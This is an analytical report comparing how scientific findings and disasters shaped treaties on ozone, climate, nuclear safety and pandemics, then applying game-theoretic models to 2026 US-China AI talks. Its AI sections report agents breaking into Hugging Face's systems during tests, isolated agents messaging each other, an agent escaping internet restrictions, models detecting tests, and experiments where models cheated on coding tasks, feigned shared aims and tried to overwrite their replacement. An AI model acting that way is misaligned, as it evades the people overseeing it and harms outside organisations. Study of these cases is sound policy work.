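Brulle told Grist, an environmental news site, that the coalition had "achieved enormous success". The rival view is that American climate policy would have failed even without the coalition, because cutting emissions was expensive and Republicans opposed regulation. A good deal of evidence supports this. In 1997 Clinton's own Treasury officials resisted deep cuts because of the cost, without disputing the science. China and India refused targets for reasons unrelated to Harrison's press releases. European voters heard much less organised denial than Americans did, yet their governments also settled for voluntary pledges in Paris.

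But the campaigns also shaped what people believed about costs. A 1998 study commissioned by the coalition put the direct cost of Kyoto at $2,700 for a family of four. An article based on coalition research gave a national cost of up to $120 billion, while the White House estimated $7 billion to $12 billion. Paul Bernstein, an economist who worked on several of the studies, later said that they had deliberately not examined the cost of failing to act. A senator who voted on cost alone may therefore have relied on the coalition's figures. If Krosnick's surveys are a guide, the party divide is also partly a result of the debate, so it is not a wholly separate cause.

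Doubt about the science probably delayed American action on climate by some years and gave reluctant politicians a respectable argument against acting. But costs and the exemption for developing countries were stronger obstacles to the Kyoto Protocol.

A recent American case supports the same conclusion. In July 2025 the Department of Energy published a report in which five scientists, chosen by the energy secretary, argued that warming would do less economic damage than most people believe. The EPA cited it when it proposed to withdraw its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger health. More than 85 researchers published a rebuttal, and in September the National Academies described the evidence of harm as "beyond scientific dispute". In January 2026 a federal judge ruled that the department had broken the law on advisory committees when it set up the group. The EPA still withdrew its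 finding in February, relying mainly on a narrower reading of the Clean Air Act.

### Why the same method failed on ozone

The CFC makers had little time to cast doubt, because scientists proved what caused the ozone hole within three years of its discovery. Their measurements left almost no room for another explanation. The case for human influence on climate was statistical in 1995 and grew stronger gradually, so critics could concede a little with each report and keep most of their argument.

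CFC producers were also easier to split than the industries opposing climate action. Once DuPont, which expected to sell the replacements for CFCs, called for a phase-out, its former allies could hardly keep claiming that the evidence was too weak. When BP left the Global Climate Coalition in October 1996, utilities, railways, steelmakers and coal companies remained, and most had nothing else to sell. Other oil and car companies left over the next few years, under pressure from shareholders and campaigners, but by then the Senate had made its position clear.

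The industries' fallback argument had opposite effects on the ozone and climate talks. Barnett wrote in 1986 that American limits alone would do little for the ozone layer and would hurt American firms. That was an argument for a treaty, and negotiators at Montreal could answer it with trade restrictions and extra time for poorer countries. The coalition made the same argument about carbon dioxide, but negotiators at Kyoto could not answer it because of the exemption agreed in Berlin.

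## What separates findings that moved treaties from findings that did not?

One common explanation of why some findings led to treaties and others did not is that scientists proved the cause quickly. In the case of CFCs, this left manufacturers little time to sow doubt. Two other explanations are that ordinary people could picture the harm and that governments were already negotiating. These conditions are easy to find once a finding is known to have led to a treaty, so each needs a definition that some findings could fail to meet.

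### Scoring seven findings

A finding is vivid if someone with no scientific training can see or picture the harm from a photograph, a map or one plain sentence. It is attributable if scientists have traced the harm to an act that governments can control, and partly attributable if they only suspect such an act or can trace only some of the harm to it. It is well timed if it arrives while governments are negotiating rules, or while a treaty in force has a fixed date for revising its shared limits. The scores are based only on what people knew when the finding came out.

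The three conditions affect a government's choice in different ways. Proof of the cause raises the expected benefit of restraint, as in the earlier example where it doubled *b* from 3 to 6. A vivid harm can make a minister give that benefit more weight, usually because voters do. Good timing doesn't change the payoffs, but it lets governments act on them faster.

| Finding | Vivid | Attributable | Well timed | What followed |
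|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallout in children's teeth, 1961 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Ban on all but underground tests, 1963 |
| Nuclear winter, 1983 | Yes | Partly | Partly | No arms cut that anyone has traced to it |
| Ozone hole, 1985 | Yes | Partly | Partly | Montreal Protocol, 1987 |
| Ozone Trends Panel, 1988 | No | Partly | Yes | Full CFC phase-out, agreed in 1990 |
| IPCC's "discernible" sentence, 1995 | No | Partly | Yes | Kyoto Protocol, 1997, which the United States never ratified |
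| IPCC report on 1.5°C, 2018 | Partly | Yes | Partly | Net-zero pledges, no new treaty |
| Pakistan floods and their attribution study, 2022 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Loss and damage fund with voluntary payments |

Nuclear winter scores "partly" on attribution because scientists disputed whether severe cooling would follow the fires, though nobody doubted that nuclear weapons would start them. The ozone hole scores "partly" on timing because governments had promised to reopen talks but had not begun them. The 2018 report also scores "partly" on timing, because under the Paris Agreement each country revises its own plan and there is no shared limit to tighten.

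A finding's vividness is a poor predictor of whether it changed a treaty. The ozone hole was famous well before scientists proved its cause, but governments agreed to the larger cuts only after the Ozone Trends Panel reported its findings, which were only percentages. Nuclear winter was at least as easy to picture as the ozone hole, but no treaty limit can be credited to it.

These three conditions alone cannot explain why outcomes differed within two pairs of findings. Nuclear winter and the ozone hole have identical scores, but only the ozone hole preceded a treaty on the problem it described. The Trends Panel and the 1995 IPCC sentence also have identical scores, but the Trends Panel preceded a phase-out that bound every member of the ozone treaty, while the IPCC sentence preceded a protocol that the world's largest economy did not join.

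Timing fits best, since some kind of agreement followed all four findings that scored "yes" on it. But governments usually open talks because some of them already want an agreement, so good timing partly reflects willingness that existed before the finding. Developing countries, for instance, had been asking for loss and damage money for three decades when the floods came.

### Four disasters as a test

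These seven cases suggested the conditions, so other cases are a fairer test of them. Many people expect disasters to work in the same way as published findings, by serving as warning shots, which are events short of catastrophe that make a larger future danger believable.

In March 1979 a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. No significant radiation escaped the containment building and nobody was physically injured, but the accident frightened people throughout the West. Fischer, in his history of the International Atomic Energy Agency, writes that customers cancelled 14 reactor orders worldwide that year and placed only eight. The agency's head, Sigvard Eklund, proposed two conventions, one requiring states to report accidents promptly and one on helping each other afterwards. The agency's governing board rejected both, deciding that clear guidelines would be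 enough. Britain, France, Canada and West Germany stressed that nuclear safety was ultimately a national responsibility.

Seven years later governments adopted both conventions. The reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986, and its fallout spread across Europe. Soviet authorities took nearly three days to disclose the accident. According to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986), the board decided on 21 May to convene experts, and experts from 62 states met on 21 July and finished both texts by 15 August. The agency's members adopted the texts on 26 September, five months after the explosion. The convention on early notification entered into force a month later and the one on assistance the following February. Fischer calls this a speed record for agreements between governments.

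The drafters could work quickly because they had a text to start from. The IAEA had circulated model agreements on mutual assistance as early as 1967, as Watanabe explains in *Multilateral conventions*. After Three Mile Island, its board rejected conventions in favour of guidelines. In the resulting *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985), experts from 19 countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, recommended that states report any release that might cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance". After Chernobyl, governments made this a duty in the 1986 convention, which uses almost the same words.

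Chernobyl also shows that the definition of timing is too narrow. The definition requires an open negotiation, and none was open in April 1986, yet the accident led to a treaty faster than any finding in the table. A ready text and an agency that both blocs already belonged to served the same purpose as an open negotiation.

The two conventions required little, however. States had to give notice only of accidents likely to affect other countries, and could insist that others keep the details confidential. For accidents with nuclear weapons, states made only voluntary promises. The Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986) reported that the Soviet delegation blamed its delay on not realising that the fallout would cross the border, an excuse that a government could still make under the convention. The agency's head, Hans Blix, called the result "the common denominator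 that was achievable today". Governments refused to make the agency's reactor safety standards binding. When they began drafting a separate Convention on Nuclear Safety in 1992, they left those standards out, partly because they feared locking in rules that would need to change.

Fukushima tested whether a disaster could produce stricter rules of that kind. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused three meltdowns at the Japanese plant, and about 160,000 people fled. The trigger was natural, but the plant's operator and regulators could control how well it was protected. Switzerland later proposed amending the Convention on Nuclear Safety to require back-up systems that would contain radioactivity in an accident. The amendment needed a two-thirds majority. Some opponents called it a matter of national sovereignty, according to elEconomista's *US, Europeans row over post-Fukushima nuclear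 safety step*, and others argued that it would get stuck in slow parliamentary ratification, The Japan Times (2015) reported. Bloomberg's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition* noted that more than half of the world's 438 reactors were at least 30 years old, and quoted the top Swiss safety official as saying that many countries also feared the expense of upgrading them.

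In February 2015 the convention's 77 members unanimously adopted a non-binding declaration instead. According to the IAEA, the conference president, Rafael Grossi, offered it after agreement on the Swiss text proved impossible. By then the harm was familiar, the cause was known and a draft had been proposed, so all three conditions seemed to hold, yet the amendment failed. But the Swiss campaign did not begin until about three years after the accident, and the shock may have worn off.

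Covid-19 was a disaster that nearly everyone on earth experienced. In December 2021, members of the World Health Organization (WHO) agreed to negotiate a new pandemic treaty, which they adopted in May 2025. They postponed a central part, an annex on how countries share samples of dangerous pathogens and the vaccines that result (WHO, 2026). The treaty cannot take effect without the annex, according to Reuters' *WHO Delays Pandemic Treaty Amid Pathogen-Sharing Dispute* (2026). Developing countries want binding contracts that guarantee them benefits in return for samples. In May 2026, WHO's members gave the negotiators another year, according to *WHA79* (Rodrigues and Ramakrishnan, 2026), written for a network that campaigns for those countries.

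The source was also harder to establish than at Chernobyl, because governments disputed whether the virus had spread from animals or escaped from a laboratory. The dispute added to the distrust between China and the United States. But proof of the origin would not have settled how to share vaccines, the issue that delayed the annex. Governments found it easier to change rules they already had. They revised the International Health Regulations in 2005, two years after the SARS outbreak, and amended them again in 2024, a year before they adopted the new treaty.

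### What Kingdon, Cash and Ungar add

The American political scientist John Kingdon's account of policy change fits Chernobyl better than the three conditions do. He described three largely independent streams: problems that people notice, solutions that specialists have worked out, and politics, such as the public mood and who holds office. When the streams come together, a "policy window" opens briefly, and somebody has to be ready to push a solution through it. After Chernobyl, the problem was obvious and the guidelines supplied a solution. The politics also helped, because most governments wanted to restore public confidence in nuclear power, and Soviet officials were unusually frank with foreign experts that August. After Fukushima, Switzerland had a problem and a solution but lacked the support of the United States and Russia.

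Kingdon's account separates two parts of "timing", a ready text and willing governments. Its weakness is that an analyst can explain any failed proposal by saying that governments were unwilling. To avoid this circularity, the analyst would need evidence of governments' willingness from before the decision, such as internal memoranda or earlier votes.

David Cash and colleagues focused more on how scientists produce and deliver a finding. They argue in *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003) that efforts to turn science into action work better when they make information more salient, credible and legitimate at the same time. Information is salient if it bears on a decision somebody has to make, credible if its users trust the science, and legitimate if they think the process was fair to everyone affected.

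Vividness cannot explain why the Trends Panel's figures for ozone loss had far more effect than the larger ones that satellite researchers had claimed earlier. Credibility and salience help explain the difference. The panel's reanalysis made its figures more credible, and they were more salient to the governments of the countries that used most of the CFCs, because they concerned the air above those countries.

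The three qualities can also conflict. The IPCC's line-by-line approval gives its summaries legitimacy, but in 1995 it made the key sentence vaguer and so less salient. Kenya likewise put legitimacy ahead of salience when it objected to a faster IPCC timetable in 2026.

In *Knowledge, ignorance and the popular culture* (2000), the sociologist Sheldon Ungar argued that the public understood ozone loss better than climate change because the ozone threat fitted "bridging metaphors" already familiar from popular culture. A hole in a protective layer needs little explanation. The ozone threat also produced what he called a "hot crisis", a sense of immediate and concrete risk that bears on everyday life. Climate change had neither advantage, so it remained "in a public limbo".

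Ungar's argument concerns what the public learned, and it explains treaties less well. Climate commitments have not grown firmer as the danger has become less remote. Public understanding of the ozone hole also cannot explain the difference between 1987 and 1990, since the image was much the same in both years. That understanding may explain why politicians found it hard to oppose controls in public, as the ridicule of the hats-and-sunglasses proposal suggests.

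Jonathan Shanklin, who helped to discover the ozone hole, gave a similar explanation in *Nature* on the 25th anniversary of the discovery. Moseman (2010), in *Why the Ozone Hole Prompted Global Action—and Why Climate Change Hasn't*, quotes him as saying that the evidence was strong, the hole "sounded threatening" and people knew of the link to cancer. He added that nobody was telling the public to change its way of life radically. That last reason concerns how much people would have to change to remove the danger, not how they pictured it.

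### Was it only the cost?

The pairs that the three conditions could not separate differ in how much governments had to spend or give up. Replacing CFCs was much cheaper than replacing fossil fuels, which helps explain why the Trends Panel was followed by a phase-out and the 1995 IPCC sentence by a weaker treaty. Replacing CFCs was also easier than giving up most of a nuclear arsenal. Similarly, after the disasters, warning a neighbour about an accident cost far less than rebuilding old reactors. The test ban let both superpowers keep testing underground, and rich countries could join the loss and damage fund without promising any particular sum.

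In hindsight, cost looks like a better predictor of which findings moved treaties than it was. UNEP's reassuring cost estimates came only in 1989, so someone judging the cost of a CFC phase-out in 1987 might have believed the industry's warnings and called it expensive. Earlier findings had also helped to lower that cost.

The scores in the table have the same problem, because whoever assigns them knows how each story ended. If the promise made at Vienna counts as an open negotiation, the ozone hole scores "yes" on timing. With that one debatable change, the table would show that an agreement followed every well-timed finding and none of the others. Three conditions with three possible scores each also allow 27 combinations, and the seven findings cover only five of them.

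The choice of cases is another weakness, because all seven findings are famous, some of them because a treaty followed, and findings that changed nothing are easily forgotten. A better test would start with a list of scientific warnings chosen without regard to what governments did in response. Scorers, ideally unaware of the outcome, would then judge each warning from documents written before governments decided.

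Three Mile Island and Chernobyl come closest to a comparison in which the burden on governments stayed the same. Governments considered the same two conventions through the same agency, and a duty to warn neighbouring countries demanded about as little of them in 1979 as in 1986. They refused that duty after Three Mile Island, which harmed nobody abroad, and accepted it after Chernobyl, which contaminated food across Europe. But Chernobyl was also far deadlier, and by then much of the text had already been drafted in the guidelines, so the comparison cannot show how much of the change was due to harm abroad.

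## What has evidence about AI changed between governments so far?

In 2026 governments had expert assessments of the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) and accidents that might serve as warnings. By the end of November the United States and China had agreed to discuss the risks and to alert each other to serious incidents, but neither had promised the other to limit what its companies could build.

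### Assessments without Washington

The *International AI Safety Report* is AI's closest equivalent to an IPCC assessment. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, leads more than 100 experts who review the published research. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominate advisers, but governments do not approve the text line by line.

In the second edition, published in February 2026, the experts wrote that AI systems had improved quickly at mathematics, programming and working without supervision. Criminals were using them in cyberattacks. Several developers had added safeguards because their tests could not rule out that a new model would help a novice make a biological weapon. Some models could also tell when they were being tested, which makes good test results less reassuring. The experts reported wide disagreement about the likelihood of the gravest danger, that people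 might lose control of AI systems, so a government could accept all of these findings and still not know whether the danger was large enough to change its choice.

The United States backed the first International AI Safety Report in 2025, but *Time* reported that it declined to back the second. It also opposed a separate panel of 40 scientists that the UN General Assembly had set up to report on AI every year. In February, 117 countries, including China, voted to approve the panel's members, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against.

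The American refusals made it less clear that rival governments were working from the same account of the science. But they are a weak sign that officials in Washington disbelieved it, since much of the evidence came from American companies that the government could question directly.

### The July intrusion

Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had been testing the agents' hacking abilities and had concluded by 20 July that the agents were probably responsible. On 26 August METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI also published its own account in August.

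Other companies reported similar incidents. On 30 July Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, and in September it disclosed a fourth incident.

Under the definitions used for the earlier findings, the Hugging Face intrusion was attributable, because OpenAI traced it to its own agents. It was only partly well timed, because the United States and China had agreed to hold talks about AI but were not negotiating rules. It killed nobody and was much less vivid than a reactor fire.

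### What the companies did

OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. In September, after an agent got past restrictions on its internet access, it stopped further work with its most capable models. It also shelved a model it had planned to release in October.

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first. In July, employees had published an open letter with a similar title, *Pacing the Frontier*. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match Anthropic's commitment, and Elon Musk posted that Amodei was right. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that the industry did not need to slow down together,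 although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. On 23 September Altman and Amodei took their warnings to the UN Security Council.

On one reading, the evidence influenced companies more than governments. OpenAI gave up training time and a product launch within weeks of discovering what its agents had done, and that timing supports a causal link. No government is known to have made a comparable sacrifice because of the July intrusion.

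But this is weaker evidence of a new willingness to cooperate than it looks. A company that cannot keep its agents out of other people's computers has good reason to stop them whatever its rivals do, if only to avoid lawsuits and losing customers. OpenAI's pauses are closer to the American position on CFCs in 1987, when the cuts were worth making even if no other country joined, than to restraint that depends on others. Amodei's second step, a common pace for the industry, would test whether companies will hold back for each other's sake, and his own company did not commit to it alone.

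### What Washington did at home

In September, President Trump answered the calls to slow down AI by saying that a strong and smart president was the only guardrail it needed. On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary, unenforceable White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, and he vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI.

His government had been willing to restrain a company in one case. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* reports that the government pressed Anthropic to disable access worldwide to two of its most capable models after a hacking incident linked to China. Anthropic, an American company, lost money and customers as a result. But the motive was to keep a rival from using the technology, and a government can want that while also wanting its own companies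 to build more powerful systems as fast as they can.

### Talks that began before the incidents

Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, met in Washington on 25 September and agreed to a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for alerting each other to incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after the Trump administration's term for AI, while the Chinese government kept "AI". ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both governments' statements, which otherwise match closely. The two sides would "exchange views on risks and benefits" and meet again by November.

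This came ten weeks after the Hugging Face intrusion in July, but the intrusion can't have been what first prompted the talks. According to Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, the two governments had already agreed to start a new round of AI safety talks at their summit in Beijing in May. Officials were reportedly considering such talks even before the summit, according to Digital Watch's *US and China reportedly weigh AI risk talks ahead of leaders’ summit*, which cites the *Wall Street Journal*. Possible topics included autonomous weapons and unexpected behaviour by AI models, the kind of event that happened in July.

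The first talks of this kind took place under the previous American president. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risk and safety, according to The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson* (2024). Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls that meeting a mismatch, because the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* argues that China saw the talks largely as a way to steady relations, much as it had used climate talks.

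The 2026 dialogue seems to have moved closer to the Chinese approach. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the exchange as part of trade consultations. The Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, and the American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, chaired it, and officials prepared the next session through the same trade mechanism, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report. This suggests another explanation for the dialogue, which is that both governments wanted to preserve a trade truce that runs until 10 January 2027 and talking about AI was an easy way to show that relations were improving.

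The incident channel is the change most likely to have resulted from the July events, because the leaders agreed on it only afterwards. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, cited the Hugging Face intrusion as a reason that steady communication had become more important. The newsletter AI Safety in China summarised the views of Chinese specialists, one of whom wanted mutual reporting of safety incidents and early warning, provided that the United States did not write the rules alone. A record of who first proposed the channel, and when, would show whether the intrusion prompted it.

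The U.S.-China AI alert channel requires little of either side. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements do not say who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. By contrast, the early-notification convention that followed Chernobyl was a treaty and defined the accidents that states had to report.

### Shenzhen, November

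On 10 November Bessent said that in the next round he wanted the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This went further than exchanging views. Two weeks later, in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri proposed discussing what developers must do before they release a system. Bessent's proposal came close to that subject, but sharing test methods does not oblige anyone to pass a test.

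Six days after Bessent's speech, the US government tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, had already criticised Washington for urging cooperation on AI while restricting exports.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent announced their agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI and that no major operation should start without a person. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement was not in any written statement after the talks. The Chinese account, which Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes from Xinhua, was more general. In it, Xi said that the two countries should prevent security risks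 and keep AI under human control.

The agreement may also be less new than Bessent suggested. In November 2024 Xi and President Biden had agreed that people, not AI, should decide on the use of nuclear weapons, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Bessent's version covers more operations but doesn't define human involvement. A commander could satisfy his wording either by approving a whole campaign once or by confirming every strike. Kitsch Liao, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends.

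### Has either government's ranking changed?

Trump's language softened. In September he said he was reluctant to add guardrails, but after Shenzhen he spoke of "joint guardrails". However, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) also quotes him as accepting regulation only if it did not "destroy trillions of dollars of value", and as telling reporters, "whoever wins SI wins." *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) records him using almost the same slogan in September. His stated view of what the race was worth therefore stayed the same through the autumn.

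His slogan describes a payoff. Suppose winning the AI race is worth 10 to a state and losing it is worth −10. If two states race, each is equally likely to win, and if neither races, both get 0. Racing also creates some chance that people lose control of AI, which is worth −100 to each state. That chance is the same whether one state races or both do.

| Chance of losing control | Both restrain | Only this state races | Both race | Only the other races |
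|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 4.5 | −5 | −14.5 |
| 20% | 0 | −12 | −20 | −28 |

At 5 per cent this is a prisoner's dilemma. At 20 per cent it is an assurance game, because a state would rather both sides held back than race alone. The change comes at about 9 per cent. But in both rows, a state that expects its rival to race does better by racing too.

This makes American behaviour hard to interpret. Bessent said that the United States had to stay ahead and that its own laboratories were the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. An official in either row could say that and also restrict chip exports, so the chip controls do not prove that Washington ignored the evidence. The better test is whether a government offers restraint if the other side does the same, and looks for ways to check. The published accounts of the September and November summits mention no such offer from either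 side. Human control of major military operations is a partial exception, but each government has its own reasons to want its generals, rather than a machine, to decide whether to start a war.

China's ranking is harder to judge because its government has said less. Tsinghua CISS observed that Beijing had not publicly set out a clear agenda for the talks. Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If they are right, China may have preferred joint restraint before any of the 2026 incidents, and Washington would have misjudged China more than AI. Talks could correct that mistake. The former officials in Chow's article valued talks for what Washington might learn about Chinese progress and weaknesses, though a government could also use that knowledge to race more effectively.

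This evidence doesn't show a change in either government's ranking. China's stated wish for cooperation also fits its interest in ending the chip controls. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* quotes an economist who thinks Beijing's priority was to stop further restrictions.

### Is it too early to tell?

By the end of November, less than five months had passed since the Hugging Face intrusion. The Montreal Protocol came more than two years after the discovery of the ozone hole was published, and the Chernobyl conventions took five months even though much of the text had already been drafted. Trump and Xi had no comparable draft on AI. Such a draft might begin with an incident channel and an exchange of testing methods, much as the Vienna Convention began with monitoring.

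American politics could also change the position without a new finding. Trump's party lost ground in the November midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned on 22 November about losing control of AI, and the Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari later called for Congress to pause advanced AI development. But she is one member of the House, and Trump remains president until January 2029.

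UDN reported that the United States and China had confirmed 27 November for the second session of their dialogue, and Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) wrote in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how their military understanding would work. Liao expects AI mistakes to keep killing people until a catastrophic one forces governments to think again. Three Mile Island and Chernobyl fit that forecast, but Fukushima does not. The Fukushima campaign began three years after the accident and failed, which is a reason not to wait too long.

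## What kinds of AI evidence could change how states rank outcomes?

Evidence that an AI system is dangerous is often also evidence that it is powerful, whereas the discovery that CFCs destroyed ozone gave governments no new reason to want CFCs. If a test shows that a model can break into a foreign power grid, a government learns of both a threat and a weapon it may want.

### When a danger is also an advantage

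In the earlier two-state example, a finding that doubled the benefit of restraint from 3 to 6 ended the prisoner's dilemma. A finding about AI may also show that the advantage a state gives up by holding back is 7 rather than 4.

| What the finding shows | Both restrain | Only the other restrains | Neither restrains | Only this state restrains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the finding | 2 | 3 | 0 | −1 |
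| More danger | 8 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| More danger and more power | 5 | 6 | 0 | −1 |

The last row is still a prisoner's dilemma because each state, though more worried than before, gains 1 by deserting a joint agreement. But the finding gives both states more reason to pay for enforcement. If inspecting each other's data centres lowered each state's payoff by 3, an agreement with inspections would leave both worse off before the finding (−1) but better off after it (2).

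The atomic bomb is a precedent, because new evidence made it look both more dangerous and more worth having. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) reports that in 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk so much that the American government could forecast when it would have a bomb, and it greatly increased its spending. The United States and Germany were at war by then and could hardly have negotiated restraint.

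### What rivals learn from a test

Test results also help governments judge how far ahead or behind they are. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how such knowledge affects a race between AI developers. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works properly rather than causing a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them. When μ is high, capability matters more to winning than choosing less safety does.

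For two teams, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 1, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| μ = 2, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| μ = 3, *e* = 1 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| μ = 1, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In every row, the race is safest when neither team knows its own strength or its rival's. Teams rarely know nothing about themselves, but Armstrong and colleagues compare this case to AI researchers who know what resources they have but not how hard the problem is. When both teams know everything, a close race is dangerous because a leader with a narrow lead has to cut corners to keep it. When each team knows only its own strength, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. If skill matters a lot, two weak teams are less likely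 than a close race, so secrecy is safer than openness. With less enmity, as in the last row, openness can be safer.

In this model the state with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues added luck, with a number *m* that sets how decisive a small lead is. A state whose score is 0.1 higher than its rival's wins 52 per cent of the time when *m* is 1, 65 per cent when it is 6 and 99 per cent when it is 50. In their main example, openness is riskier than secrecy only when *m* is above about 6. Below that, a state gains too little from cutting corners to justify the danger, even if it knows the race is close.

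Secrecy can also be dangerous. In the late 1950s Khrushchev boasted about his long-range missiles without showing them, and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961 the United States had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had 4, and by 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. Emery-Xu and colleagues use this case to illustrate their model, but they have only one example for each combination of secrecy and closeness, which is too few to test it.

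Publishing the same test result could therefore calm one race and speed up another. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that American models stay about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Nobody knows how decisive a few months would be, so this could be a comfortable lead or a close race. Both race models leave out treaties and assume that states already know how dangerous it is to cut corners.

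### Evidence that shrinks the prize

A finding is more likely to change a government's ranking if it makes winning look less valuable. In the earlier race example, winning was worth 10 and losing control of AI −100. If a finding raised the chance of losing control to 15 per cent, a state that raced alone would lose 6.5 on average, so it would prefer that both held back. If the finding also doubled the value of winning, the state would gain 2 on average by racing alone, and the dilemma would remain.

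Suppose scientists show that the winner could not rely on its AI to follow orders, which halves the value of winning to 5. Racing alone is then slightly worse than joint restraint, even at a 5 per cent chance of losing control, and the race becomes an assurance game. Sagan's claim that a nuclear attacker would freeze its own country would likewise have lowered the value of winning.

Six kinds of AI evidence differ in how they could change states' ranking of outcomes, how vivid they are, whether anyone can trace the harm to AI, and whether rivals would share it.

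| Evidence | Vivid | Traceable to AI | Rivals share the harm | Effect on the value of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real incidents | Varies | Varies | Varies | Raises it if the AI obeyed orders, lowers it if not |
| Capability tests | No | Yes | Not shown | Raises it |
| Experiments on deception | Partly | Yes | Yes, if it spreads beyond the laboratory | Lowers it |
| Misuse trials | Yes, if novices succeed | Yes | Yes, for an epidemic | Little change |
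| AI speeding up AI research | No | Partly | Not shown | Raises it most |
| Cheap, effective safeguards | No | Not relevant | Not relevant | Little change, but restraint costs less |

Capability tests are the most common evidence and the most ambiguous. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a review of treaty proposals, note that small changes to a test's wording can considerably change a model's score. They also cite a researcher named Righetti, who points out that a model that fails a test of a dangerous skill is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model that answers questions about biology may still be unable to help a beginner make a weapon.

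Righetti suggested starting from the result that would persuade a policymaker and working backwards to a study that could produce it, such as a randomised trial of whether people without training could make a biological weapon. In February 2026 Hong and colleagues published a similar trial, in which 153 novices did laboratory work. Of those with AI help, 5.2 per cent completed the core task, against 6.6 per cent of those without it, which is four people against five if the groups were about equal in size. The trial was too small to rule out a useful effect, and it tested models from mid-2025. Still, a government that read it would have had reason to worry slightly less.

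A later trial in which novices succeeded could matter more than its place in the table suggests. States with their own weapons laboratories gain little from a system that helps amateurs, and an epidemic would spread across borders. Rivals could agree to keep such help from the public while competing over everything else. The nuclear powers did something similar when they agreed to stop other countries from acquiring the bomb.

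Experiments on deception are the most promising evidence for a wider agreement, because no government wants a weapon that disobeys it. Researchers have caught models cheating on coding tasks, pretending to share their developers' aims and, in one test, trying to overwrite the model that was due to replace them. But models usually behaved this way in a small share of runs and in artificial settings. An official may also expect engineers to fix the fault, and so still expect the benefits of AI, only later.

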